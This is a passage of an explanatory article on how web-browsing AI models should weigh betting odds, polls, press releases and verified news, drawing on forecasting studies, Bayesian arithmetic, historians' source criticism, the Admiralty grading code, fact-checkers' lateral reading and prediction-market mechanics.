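# How AI models that search the web should weigh betting odds, polls, press releases and news reports

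## How a browsing model turns web pages into an answer

A browsing model is a language model that runs its own web searches and reads the pages before it answers. ChatGPT, Perplexity and xAI's Grok work this way when a question depends on recent events. Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software fetches documents when the user asks a question and adds them to the model's input, so the answer can draw on them as well as on what the model learned in training.

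A search returns very different kinds of pages. Suppose a user asks, ten days before the second round of a mayoral election, "Will candidate A win the runoff?" Nobody knows yet, but the web has plenty of relevant material, most of which falls into four categories. Betting odds are the prices at which people trade contracts, or place bets, on A winning. An opinion poll is a tally of the answers that a sample of voters gave to a pollster. A press release is a statement of what an organisation, here probably A's campaign, wants the public to hear. Verified reporting is what a newsroom has checked against documents, witnesses or independent sources before publishing it.

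One list of search results may include a betting contract at 62 cents (which implies a chance of roughly 62%, before fees), a poll with candidate A on 51%, a campaign statement about momentum and a newspaper's account of a court ruling on postal ballots. A model that treats all four alike can produce a badly wrong answer, and the reader will see little sign of the error.

### From a question to a list of pages

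Models usually rewrite a user's question before sending it to a search engine. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher wants the latest on cancer drugs that target a molecule called CCR8. ChatGPT might start with "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look over the results, and then search for "CHS-114 conference 2025", which contains a term the user never typed. Some products run far more searches, such as Deep Search in Google Finance, which Google says issues up to hundreds at once for a single question.

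*FORECASTGYM* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) describes this stage in unusual detail. The study used 150 open questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Every two days for a fortnight in September 2026, a language model wrote up to four search queries for each question. These covered the rule and source that would settle the question, the latest news, how often such events happen, and why the likely outcome might fail. For the runoff, that would mean the election office's rules for declaring a winner, this week's coverage, the record of first-round leaders in past runoffs, and the case against A. A model that searches only for news about A limits the evidence it can find.

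The choice of search service also affects which pages a model reads. Tao and colleagues sent the same initial queries to four commercial services. Serper returns Google's ranked results, and Exa searches its own index by meaning instead of by keyword. Tavily and Parallel are built for language models and return page content, or excerpts picked for the query. Four in five of the web addresses appeared in only one service's results. Two assistants using different services could easily read mostly different pages for the same question about the runoff.

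Commercial services largely keep their ranking methods out of public view; OpenAI mentions only "multiple factors" meant to favour relevant, reliable information. In one common method, an encoder turns the question and each document into a long list of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts on similar subjects, and the system picks the documents closest to the question. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, used this method to search the archive of Evrópuvefur, a government-funded Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. This kind of closeness mostly measures topic, so a campaign's boast about a poll and a newspaper's check of that boast will tend to get similar numbers because they discuss the same thing in much the same words.

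### How a source loses its label

Even when a search returns the right page, the model may see only part of it. Long pages are slow and expensive to process, so many systems split them into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, score each passage against the query, and give the model only the best ones. This can leave out the information that identifies the type of page, which tends to be at the top or bottom. Labels such as "Opinion", "Sponsored" or "Press release" appear above the headline, and a poll's sponsor, dates and sample size appear in a note at the end.

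A local newspaper might repost a campaign statement under a press-release tag. If the statement's sixth paragraph, "A now leads by eight points among likely voters", matches the query better than anything else on the page, the model receives that paragraph with the newspaper's web address but without the tag. The campaign's claim then looks like the newspaper's own finding. The model can recover the number's provenance, meaning where it first came from and how it reached the page, only by opening the whole page or searching again.

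Only 36.8% of the documents that Tao and colleagues collected had a publication date. Of those, 6.7% were dated after the day they were retrieved, typically because a page previewing an event was labeled with the event's date. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models they tested, mistook undated pages about a 2018 win for news of an upcoming match. A model answering a question about a runoff could similarly mistake an old poll of the same two candidates for a current one.

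The model then writes a single answer, whereas a search engine gives its user a ranked list of links to inspect. Einarsson and colleagues point out that it can be harder to see where that answer's information came from, and they tried to measure what readers of such answers can't see. Before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming EU accession talks, they had Google's Gemini models answer 287 questions twice, once from Evrópuvefur's archive of vetted articles and once from the open web. Five social-science students with a background in European affairs then reviewed answers and flagged any cited source they thought unfit.

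Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they checked (35%), far more often for being untrustworthy than for being irrelevant, even though the model had instructions to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. Their written comments were mostly about the type of source: 17 objected to a partisan or otherwise non-objective outlet, 16 to an opinion piece, and 15 to a secondary report where a primary source was available. The bad sourcing didn't show in the prose, since answers with a flagged source addressed the question 90% of the time, against 93% for the others.

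This evidence is limited because it comes from five reviewers and one small country, and the reviewers could see which answers came from the web. Still, these are the complaints one would expect about a system that retrieves by topic. When the model could use only a vetted archive, which ended in 2013, its answers addressed the question less than half the time, compared with 91.5% of the time when it used the web.

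### Market prices in chatbots and newsrooms

Betting prices now also reach users through direct data feeds, under deals that the market operators have struck with AI companies and news organisations.

In July 2026 ChatGPT began showing odds from Kalshi, an American prediction market, to people who asked about upcoming World Cup matches. *OpenAI is showing Kalshi’s World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* (The Next Web, 2026) reported odds of roughly 60 percent that France would beat Spain in their semifinal. The figures were labelled "Source: Kalshi" but had no link, and OpenAI did not disclose whether any payment was involved. *Kalshi Odds in ChatGPT is the Peanut Butter and Chocolate of Things* (Dellinger, 2026) noted that OpenAI's rules put labelled advertisements below a response, so the company presumably did not regard the odds as a paid placement. The tournament ended that month, and by late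 August OpenAI's help page no longer mentioned Kalshi. The feature has probably lapsed, though the page did not announce its end.

Google's arrangement is broader. It added data from both Kalshi and its rival Polymarket to Google Finance, and The Next Web reported that by July 2026 the same data appeared in Google's search results. A more recent sign comes from a press release and should be treated with caution. In *Study Finds Prediction Markets in Half of Sampled Midterm Forecast Searches* (2026), the gambling-review site CasinoReviews.net announced that it had sampled 140 Google results pages across 14 American cities before the November elections.

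The deals with Perplexity and Grok are older. MediaPost's *Perplexity Forms News-Summary Partnership With Polymarket* reports that in August 2024 Perplexity agreed to pair its news summaries with Polymarket's live probabilities, and Polymarket agreed to show Perplexity's summaries to its own visitors. Perplexity added Kalshi's odds on college basketball in March 2025. Axios' *Perplexity, Kalshi prediction market partner on March Madness* (2025) cites a source who said neither company was paying the other. In June 2025 the social network X made Polymarket its official partner, with Grok supplying commentary on events, according to MediaPost's *X Names Polymarket Its Official 'Prediction Market Partner'*. A month later xAI also signed with Kalshi, but Legal Sports Report's *Kalshi To Integrate Elon Musk's xAI Into Prediction Markets* reports that this agreement puts Grok's analysis on the exchange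 rather than the exchange's odds in Grok. Announcements this old are poor evidence of what either chatbot displays in December 2026, but they show how a loop can form in which traders read a chatbot's summary, trade on it, and move a price that the chatbot then reports.

The news organisations' deals are more recent. CNN and CNBC both signed with Kalshi in December 2025, and Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025) describes CNN's deal as covering television, digital and social channels. *Polymarket to Distribute Prediction Data to Dow Jones Outlets* (Doherty, 2026) reports the January agreement that brought Polymarket's data to the *Wall Street Journal* and *Barron's*. The Next Web listed that agreement among such partnerships in July. *Kalshi Sells Prediction Market Data to Fox, Expanding Beyond Trading* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that Fox signed a multi-year contract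 with Kalshi in April.

Who pays whom in these deals was still largely undisclosed in April, according to CJR's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026). CBS News, however, disclosed in the description of its October video *The hottest midterm races on Kalshi* (2026) that Kalshi is sponsoring the use of its data in the network's election coverage. That same month, Sataua (2026) reported in *Most Americans oppose election betting* that networks were adding market prices to their midterm coverage while 60% of Americans opposed betting on election results.

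A browsing model can no longer tell from a web address what kind of evidence is behind it. In *How Kalshi infects the news*, Rupar and Legum (2026) counted 58 CNBC articles in about seven months that, in their judgement, did little more than advertise a Kalshi market. According to one June headline, traders expected Karen Bass and Spencer Pratt to reach the runoff for mayor of Los Angeles, but Pratt did not. A single miss is little evidence against a market, since an outcome with an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five. But if a passage from that article were quoted with CNBC's address and without the words about traders, it would pass for reporting.

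### How far a piece of evidence should move the answer

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

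In the runoff example, now with invented figures, the model has no reason to favour either candidate before searching, so the odds on A are 1 to 1. It then finds a poll with A ahead. If 75% of eventual winners and 25% of eventual losers lead a poll like this one at this stage, the ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. The odds become 3 to 1, and A's chance rises to 75%.

In the next source, a press release, the campaign says that private polling shows A winning. Campaigns that are winning put out such statements perhaps 90% of the time, and campaigns that are losing perhaps 80%, because they need to keep up the spirits of donors and volunteers. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, which raises the odds from 3 to 3.375 and A's chance from 75% to 77%. The change is this small even without assuming that the release contains a lie.

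Now suppose the label is lost before the release reaches the model, and the model takes the release for a second, independent poll. It multiplies by 3 again, gets odds of 9 to 1, and tells the user that A has a 90% chance. The difference between 77% and 90% comes entirely from mistaking a press release for a poll.

The ratio depends on both the evidence and the claim. The press release is almost no evidence about who will win, but it is nearly conclusive evidence that A's campaign is publicly predicting victory. A checked report that a court has removed A's opponent from the ballot might have a ratio in the hundreds, because newsrooms rarely publish that about someone who goes on to win. A market price needs different handling because it is already a probability. The traders have probably seen the same poll, so combining the price with the poll's ratio would count the poll twice.

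### Scoring the forecasts

A single election cannot show whether 77% was a better answer than 90%, so researchers judge forecasts over many questions, using two measures. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. In the test by Tao and colleagues, events that Claude Sonnet 5 gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time, so its calibration was very poor at low probabilities.

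The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. If A wins, a 77% forecast scores (0.77 − 1)² = 0.053 and a 90% forecast scores 0.010, so the bolder forecast looks better. If A loses, the scores are 0.593 and 0.810. If candidates like A win 77 out of a hundred such runoffs, the 77% forecast averages 0.177 and the 90% forecast averages 0.194, so the score rewards a forecaster for stating the probability it has grounds for.

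Tao and colleagues scored five models this way on 144 settled questions. All five read the same stored pages, collected through Tavily before anyone knew the outcomes, and none saw the market's price.

| Forecaster | Brier score with the pages | Brier score without them | Forecasts on the right side of 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 | 0.266 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | 0.260 | 64.2% |
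| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | 0.300 | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | 0.258 | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | 0.279 | 59.7% |
| Market price | 0.176 | | 71.9% |

Without the pages, every model did worse than a constant 50% forecast, so any skill these forecasts have depends on the search. The choice of search service mattered more than the choice among the four models in the main comparison. Gemini's score ranged from 0.212 with Parallel to 0.255 with Serper, a wider gap than the one between GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after the questions had settled, served as a separate check.

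The market beat all the models, though the comparison is not quite even because traders could use any information. On standard sports bets, which made up more than half of the questions, the models came within 0.004 of the market. Nearly all of the gap came from other subjects, such as album sales, review scores and awards. Averaged together, the four main models were as well calibrated as the market, but only about half as good at giving different probabilities to questions that turned out differently.

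To find out why, Tao and colleagues told Gemini the outcomes and had it review the cases where the models had trailed the market most. Gemini attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public facts missing from the pages as to facts the models had read but misjudged. A language model's diagnosis calls for some caution, but individual cases illustrate both problems. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales. The market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album opened with 61,000. The models misjudged facts they had read when asked whether the Panama Canal would have more than 225 transits in a week. Every model had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, but three still put the chance between 43% and 60%, compared with the market's 6%.

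In a separate run, Gemini could see the market's quotes while trading. About half of the gap between its forecasts and the market price remained. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's.

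## Rules for judging sources from historians, intelligence analysts and fact-checkers

The runoff example used made-up likelihood ratios. With real pages, a model has to work out how much weight to give a campaign statement or a court report, usually without knowing much about who wrote it or why. Historians, intelligence analysts and fact-checkers regularly face this problem, and all three professions have written procedures for it.

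### What historians ask about a document

The German historian Ernst Bernheim set out the historians' procedure in an 1889 textbook, and Langlois and Seignobos's *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898) turned it into something close to a questionnaire. The procedure has two stages. In external criticism, the historian establishes whether a document is what it appears to be by finding out who made it, when, and from what earlier sources. In internal criticism, the historian considers, for each statement in the document, whether the author could have known the truth and would have told it.

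Some of the external methods work on the web almost unchanged. An undated document was probably written after the latest event it mentions and before the next event its author would surely have included. If an undated article on the runoff covers the first-round count but not the endorsement that the third-placed candidate gave A two days later, it was probably written in those two days. Nearly two thirds of the pages that Tao and colleagues collected had no publication date, so a model could use this method often.

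Historians also check whether other sources mention a document. Langlois and Seignobos give the example of a charter supposedly issued by the Merovingian kings, who ruled the Franks until the eighth century. If nobody quoted it before the seventeenth century, and the only person known to have seen it was a scholar convicted of fraud, it is probably a forgery. A leaked internal poll deserves similar suspicion if it appears on only one website and neither the pollster nor any newspaper mentions it.

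Judging a source also means separating the author's words from later additions. Copyists accidentally copied marginal notes into medieval texts, and later writers continued chronicles without marking where their own work began. News sites create a similar problem when they update a story all day under its original byline. A model may then credit the morning's reporter with a claim that an editor added at night.

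These checks remove bad documents, but they don't establish that anything in a genuine one is true. Langlois and Seignobos therefore apply their internal questions to each statement separately, because an author can be right on one point and wrong on another. Some of the questions concern the author's good faith. Did the author stand to gain from being believed? Did a rule or custom oblige the author to record things as normal when they weren't? Did loyalty, vanity, a wish to please the audience or the urge to tell a good story lead the author to distort the truth? The historian has to answer these from the author's point of view, and to consider both the author's private interests and the group the author was working for.

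To judge accuracy, historians also ask whether the author was in a position to see the event, wrote it down promptly, and cared enough to get it right. For facts that no single person can observe, such as the number of dead in a battle, they ask what data the author had and how competently he used them.

Suppose A's campaign announces that its volunteers have knocked on 40,000 doors. The campaign gains if people believe this, and no one person witnessed all the visits. The total comes from adding up reports by local organisers, who may also have had reasons to round up. The same press release might announce a rally at the town hall at six on Saturday. A model can take that almost at face value, since a false time would not help the campaign and hundreds of people would notice.

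The rally is the kind of fact that, according to Langlois and Seignobos, authors seldom misstate. This kind includes facts that readers could easily check, incidental details in which the author has no interest, and facts that damage the author's own cause. The two historians advise care with damaging facts, because readers can easily misread what the author wanted. Charles IX of France falsely boasted of having organised the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of 1572, which a modern reader could easily mistake for a confession. An email in which A's campaign tells supporters that A is four points behind looks like an admission, but campaigns also send such emails to raise money.

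A genuine official record can still be false in its details. A signature on the minutes of a meeting shows that the signer accepted them, but not that he attended. Reporters have also written up meetings they never attended. Most statements in most documents are second-hand, and even a general describing his own battle relies largely on what his officers told him. Historians therefore try to trace a claim back to whoever first observed the fact, and treat everyone in between as a copyist. If a newspaper quotes candidate A's campaign on its private polling, a model should judge the reliability of the campaign's pollster, because the newspaper's reputation is mainly a reason to believe that the campaign made the claim.

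Langlois and Seignobos consider distrust almost as harmful as credulity when it goes as far as that of Père Hardouin, a French scholar who attributed the works of Virgil and Horace to medieval monks. They expect the procedure to produce probabilities and hardly ever a firm conclusion. The one exception is that they reject outright any statement whose author could have had no information on the matter.

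### Separate grades for the source and the information

Intelligence analysts need a shorter notation because they often use reports that someone else has graded. British naval intelligence developed one during the Second World War, now known as the Admiralty code or NATO system. Defence and security organisations have used it widely since the 1940s, according to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025). Each report gets a letter grade for its source and a number grade for its information.

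| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter rates how reliable the source is in general, apart from the particular claim. It rests mainly on the source's record, so a source nobody has used before gets an F. The number depends on how well the information fits what the analysts already have. A 1 requires corroboration from a second source that did not get the claim from the first, which can be hard to establish on the web. A 5 typically means the report contradicts earlier ones.

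It is useful to rate the source separately from the claim. A good regional newspaper might report that candidate A has pulled out of the race, contradicting everything else the model has read, which would be a B5. An anonymous account might post the text of a court ruling that matches the copy on the court's own website, which would be an F1. A system that stores a single trust score for each publisher handles both cases badly because it accepts the withdrawal on the newspaper's reputation and discards the ruling.

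British police grade sources in a similar way. Under College of Policing guidance, officers should establish how a source got its information, and sources can include things other than people, such as closed-circuit television. An officer still needs to know where a camera was pointing, even though it has no motives. This approach is helpful for a browsing model, which reads a lot of material from price feeds and databases.

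In practice people have trouble keeping the letter and number grades apart. Kelly and colleagues cite research from 1968 in which most reports received matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3, as though the letter determined the number. They also describe a 1975 experiment in which US Army captains read reports with different grades and chose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. The captains later assigned a probability to each grade, and in a third of cases these probabilities did not support the earlier choice. Some of the same researchers had previously found that analysts' ratings varied more from one occasion to the next when the grades conflicted, as in A5 or E1, though the samples were small.

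A model would probably have the same trouble if developers just gave it the labels. "Usually reliable" might mean right 60% of the time or 95%, and the model should change its beliefs much more in the second case.

### How fact-checkers read a website

Fact-checkers have less time than historians and often no record of the source to consult. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) observed ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford as they evaluated live websites while thinking aloud. Participants could leave a site and search the web whenever they liked. The paper reports three of the six tasks.

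In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two medical organisations and had up to five minutes for each. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

Participants also had to assess minimumwage.com, a project of the Employment Policies Institute. Neither the site nor the institute's pages disclosed that both were products of a public relations firm that lobbies for the restaurant and hotel industries. Participants had five minutes, and those who hadn't reached the institute by then got a hint and up to three minutes more. The last task was to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine California schoolchildren who sued over teacher tenure. It was David Welch, a Silicon Valley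 entrepreneur.

| Measure | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment of the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Assessment of the Academy (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Assessment of minimumwage.com before any hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Average time to find the institute behind it | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Share who traced it to the PR firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
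| Quality of the answer on the lawsuit (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average time to name the lawsuit's backer | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

Every fact-checker considered the Academy more reliable than the College. Five of the historians equivocated, and 60% of the students chose the College.

The groups differed mainly in where they looked. Historians and students tended to stay within the website and judge it by its own features. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references at the end of the College's article, generally as a sign of quality, although two of the ten references were to Yahoo News blogs and one was to a free online dictionary. Fact-checkers judged a page by leaving it to see what other people had written about its publisher, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading.

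One fact-checker spent six seconds on the minimum-wage article, opened the site's "About" page, and then spent three seconds on the institute's home page. She found the institute's description of itself as a non-profit research organisation unhelpful. After about half a minute she searched for its name, skipped the first four results, and opened an entry on SourceWatch, a website about lobbying and public relations, which described the institute as a front group. She followed a citation there to a National Public Radio story and searched within it for the institute's name. A little over two minutes after starting, she had the right answer and had barely read the original article.

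Lateral reading is sometimes slower. The fact-checkers took the longest of any group on the lawsuit task because they studied the search results before opening any, then confirmed Welch's name in a second source. One student found the name in 34 seconds on a teachers' union's campaign site and stopped there. His answer was correct, but he would have been just as confident if the site had been wrong.

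The samples are small, and Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that other websites might have produced different results. The choice of sites and the scoring both favoured people who investigate publishers. On minimumwage.com, readers could get full marks only by finding the PR firm, and they had to leave the two sites to find it. The experiment is good evidence that lateral reading exposes disguised organisations, but it doesn't measure how often a reader of ordinary pages needs it.

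In a trial published in 2022, Wineburg and several colleagues tested whether students in high-school government classes across an American school district could learn lateral reading. The 271 students who took six 50-minute lessons improved more at judging online material than 228 students in regular classes. College students who learned lateral reading in a civics course also did better than those in comparison classes. These results are encouraging, though neither trial shows that the habit lasts for years.

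Mike Caulfield, an American digital-literacy educator, condensed the method into four steps with the acronym SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotations and images to their original context. In the earlier example of a news page with the sentence "A now leads by eight points among likely voters", the model would hold off using the number, look up who publishes the page, search for fuller reports of the poll, and trace the figure back to the campaign statement it came from. Finding better coverage often makes the other steps unnecessary. If the pollster has published the full results, the model doesn't need to judge whether the news page is reliable.

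The International Fact-Checking Network, based at the Poynter Institute, launched a code of principles for fact-checkers in 2016. Signatories commit to being non-partisan, to disclosing their sources, funding and methods, and to correcting errors honestly. A model can look for most of these practices on any news site by checking whether an article links to its evidence, whether the publisher names its owners, and whether old stories carry corrections. But the code covers an organisation's process, so a signatory can still get a verdict wrong. Most newspapers have never applied to join because their main work isn't fact-checking, so a model shouldn't count a missing signature against them.

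### The trouble with checklists

Many college libraries teach students to evaluate a page with a checklist. The CRAAP test, for example, covers currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose, and other checklists have up to 30 questions. Wineburg and McGrew object that the page's owner controls most of the answers. Anyone can add an author's name, a list of references, a street address and a .org domain, and fix the typos. They argue that checklists may even make students easier to fool. The objection is at least as serious for a language model, since other language models can produce polished text at almost no cost.

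The historians' questions and the SIFT steps are also lists, but I think the objection mostly doesn't apply to them, because a careful reader looks for the answers outside the page.

Checking whether an article has a named author favors sources that look professional. It is harder to deceive a reader who looks up what people with no stake in the matter have written about that author, because the deceiver then has to get material onto other people's websites.

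In 1898, Langlois and Seignobos observed that readers trust talented writers too easily and that precise details create a false appearance of truth. They concluded that the more artistically interesting a statement is, the more suspicion it deserves. That goes too far for the web, where careful newspapers also write well. A model would do better to treat good presentation as almost no evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

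### A formula for a partly reliable source

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model partly reliable sources in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). Their model makes it possible to put numbers on the historians' questions. A source is reliable with probability r, and a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source says "yes" with probability a, whether or not the claim is true.

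If the claim is true, a "yes" can come from a reliable source, or from an unreliable one that happens to say "yes". The total probability is r + (1 − r)a. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source says "yes", with probability (1 − r)a. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio of a "yes" = [r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a]

With r = 0.8 and a = 0.5, the numerator is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and the denominator is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the ratio is 9. A claim that started at even odds rises to a 90% probability.

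Suppose the source has a motive to say "yes", which raises a to 0.9. The ratio becomes 0.98 ÷ 0.18, or about 5.4, and the same claim rises only to 84%. But a "no" from this source becomes much stronger evidence, because an unreliable source now says "no" only 10% of the time. The ratio against the claim is 0.82 ÷ 0.02 = 41. This is the historians' rule about statements that damage the author's own cause, and they warned that it depends on reading the motive correctly.

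| Source (illustrative figures) | r | a | Ratio for a "yes" | Ratio against the claim for a "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usually reliable, no motive | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Usually reliable, motive to say "yes" | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 41 |
| The poll in the runoff example | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| The campaign's press release | 0.1 | 0.889 | 1.125 | 2 |

The bottom two rows repeat the ratios from the runoff example. In the campaign's row, a "no" means the campaign releases no statement about its private polling. Silence would be stronger evidence than the boast, since losing campaigns in the example stay silent twice as often as winning ones.

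Motive alone cannot reduce the ratio below 1/(1 − r). With r at 0.8, even a source that says "yes" every time it is unreliable has a ratio of 5, because the formula still includes an 80% chance that it is telling the truth. The campaign's ratio is so low mainly because its r is 0.1. Changes in r also matter a great deal when r is high. If a stays at 0.5, raising r from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the ratio from 9 to 39. A model with time for only a few extra searches should probably use them to find out who is behind a page and how accurate they have been. If r is 0, the ratio is exactly 1, which agrees with the historians' verdict on authors who could have known nothing.

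The formula also shows a problem with the Admiralty code, whose users are supposed to grade the source and the information independently. Suppose the usually reliable source with no motive reports something that had only a 10% chance of being true. The report raises the claim's probability to 50%, but it also lowers the chance that the source is reliable from 80% to 44%, because an unreliable source is more likely than a reliable one to report something improbable. If other evidence then proves the claim true, the chance that the source is reliable rises to 89%. It is therefore reasonable for the two grades to depend on each other to some extent, but users make a mistake when they let the source's letter grade determine the information's number grade without looking at the claim.

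The model simplifies a lot. It assumes a reliable source never makes a mistake, so one false report would reduce r to zero, but no sensible reader would write off a newspaper over one error. It also fixes r before the source reports anything, although a newspaper may be excellent on court rulings and poor on polls. Both r and a have to be estimated, preferably from a record of the source's past claims on the same subject.

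### What a model can check by searching

A browsing model can do most of lateral reading without help. It can look up a publisher, search for independent coverage, trace a quotation to its origin, compare two texts for copied passages and date an article from the events it mentions. The fact-checkers visited an average of six sites before reaching a conclusion about minimumwage.com, a modest number for software.

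The searches have to be good, though. One historian in the experiment tried to investigate minimumwage.com by typing its name as separate words, and got a page of results from the organisation itself. Adding "conservative?" didn't help, and she went back to reading the site. A model that writes its own queries can fail in the same way. It may also miss what the fact-checkers learned from the results page before opening anything. One of them spent nearly 20 seconds reading the results for the lawsuit and skipped the top three, which all had ties to Welch's organisation. A model that receives only the best-matching passages doesn't get the full list of results to choose from.

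Models may not use the right information even when they have it. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) found that models able to identify the better source did not consistently act on that judgement. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repeating a weaker source's claim could reverse models' preference for governments and newspapers.

Other steps need something that a search can't supply, such as access to court files, subscription archives and a pollster's full tables, which may all be closed to the model. But opening the original document isn't always the best use of time. In the tenure case, one historian spent nearly three minutes on the legal filing, which never mentioned Welch, and didn't find the answer.

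Assigning an Admiralty letter also requires a record of how a source has performed over time. A language model's training data gives it a general impression of famous outlets, but may include nothing about a local news site that opened last year. Unless its developers give it a record that lasts between conversations, it also can't take into account that the same site misled it yesterday. Until it has such a record, it should grade most small publishers F, which means their reliability can't be judged.

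Finally, some checks require a person to go somewhere or ask someone. Part of the evidence against the Employment Policies Institute came from a *New York Times* reporter who visited its address and saw no sign of an office there. The fact-checker could find this in two minutes because the reporter had already made the trip. Perhaps nobody has visited the address of a campaign group that appeared three weeks before the runoff. To check A's private polling, a reporter can call the pollster and ask for the dates, the sample and the wording of the questions, but a model that only reads pages has to treat the polling claim as unchecked until someone publishes the answers.

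## Betting odds: what a price shows and when it misleads

A betting price comes from trades between mostly anonymous people, so a model has no author's record to look up. The useful checks are on the contract and the market where people trade it.

### How a contract trades and pays out

A yes/no contract on a prediction market usually pays $1 or nothing. Someone who buys "A wins the runoff" at 62 cents gains 38 cents if A wins and loses 62 cents otherwise. The bet breaks even on average if A has a 62% chance of winning, so people read the price as a probability. Another trader takes the opposite side by buying "no" for 38 cents, and the exchange holds the combined dollar until the contract settles.

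An exchange lists the offers that nobody has yet accepted in an order book. For the runoff it might look like this:

| Offers to buy "yes" | Offers to sell "yes" |
| --- | --- |
| 400 contracts at 61 cents | 250 contracts at 63 cents |
| 900 contracts at 58 cents | 1,000 contracts at 66 cents |

The spread is the gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, here 2 cents. A website that displays 62 cents is probably showing the midpoint of the spread, though some show the price of the last trade, which may be days old. If the best offers were 40 and 84 cents, the midpoint would still be 62, but the offers would only place A's chance somewhere between 40% and 84%.

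The book also determines the market's liquidity, meaning how much people can trade without moving the price much. A buyer who wants 1,000 contracts gets 250 at 63 cents and 750 at 66, for $652.50 in total. The lowest remaining offer is then 66 cents, the midpoint is 63.5, and the last trade price has jumped to 66.

Some sites set prices with a formula instead of an order book. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes the formula used on Manifold, where people mostly bet play money. An algorithm holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, quotes a price of n/(n + y), and keeps the product of y and n constant when someone buys. If it holds 100 of each, the price is 50%, and a purchase of about 10.6 units of currency raises it to 55%. If it holds 10,000 of each, the same move takes about 1,055 units. A model that read only the percentage could not tell the two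 markets apart.

After the event, the exchange settles the contract under its written rules, which often name a deciding source such as an election office. Until the contract settles, its price is still a forecast, even if voting has ended. For this reason, Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, scored prices from the 2024 American elections against certified results. Some races were still undecided when the study's trading data ended, and news organisations called one California House seat only on 3 December. A model that treated the last price as the result would have recorded the wrong winner in some races.

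### Converting bookmakers' odds

A bookmaker sets the odds and takes the other side of each bet. Decimal odds are the total payout per unit staked, including the stake, so the implied probability is 1 divided by the odds. Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.80 on candidate A and 2.10 on the opponent:

1 ÷ 1.80 = 55.6% and 1 ÷ 2.10 = 47.6%

These add up to 103.2%, but they should total 100% because one of the two has to win. The extra 3.2 points are the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each figure by 1.032 removes the margin and leaves 53.8% for A and 46.2% for the opponent. A model that skipped this step would overstate both candidates' chances.

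The same price on A can also appear as 4/5 in British fractional odds or −125 in American odds. Exchange prices need a similar correction. In the order book above, "yes" costs 63 cents and "no" costs 39, for a total of $1.02 before fees. Crane and Strumpf rescaled the odds of about two dozen British bookmakers in this way and took the median.

Rescaling assumes that the bookmaker spreads the margin in proportion to each probability. Bookmakers often build a disproportionate share of it into the odds on candidates with little chance, so the rescaled probabilities for those candidates are still too high.

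### When a price is a probability

Even a corrected price is only what people were willing to pay. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006), the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz worked out when it equals the traders' average belief. In their main case, traders are cautious in a particular way (economists call it log utility), and bet more the further the price is from what they believe. A trader with wealth w who puts the chance at q, facing a price p, buys this many "yes" contracts:

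w(q − p) / [p(1 − p)]

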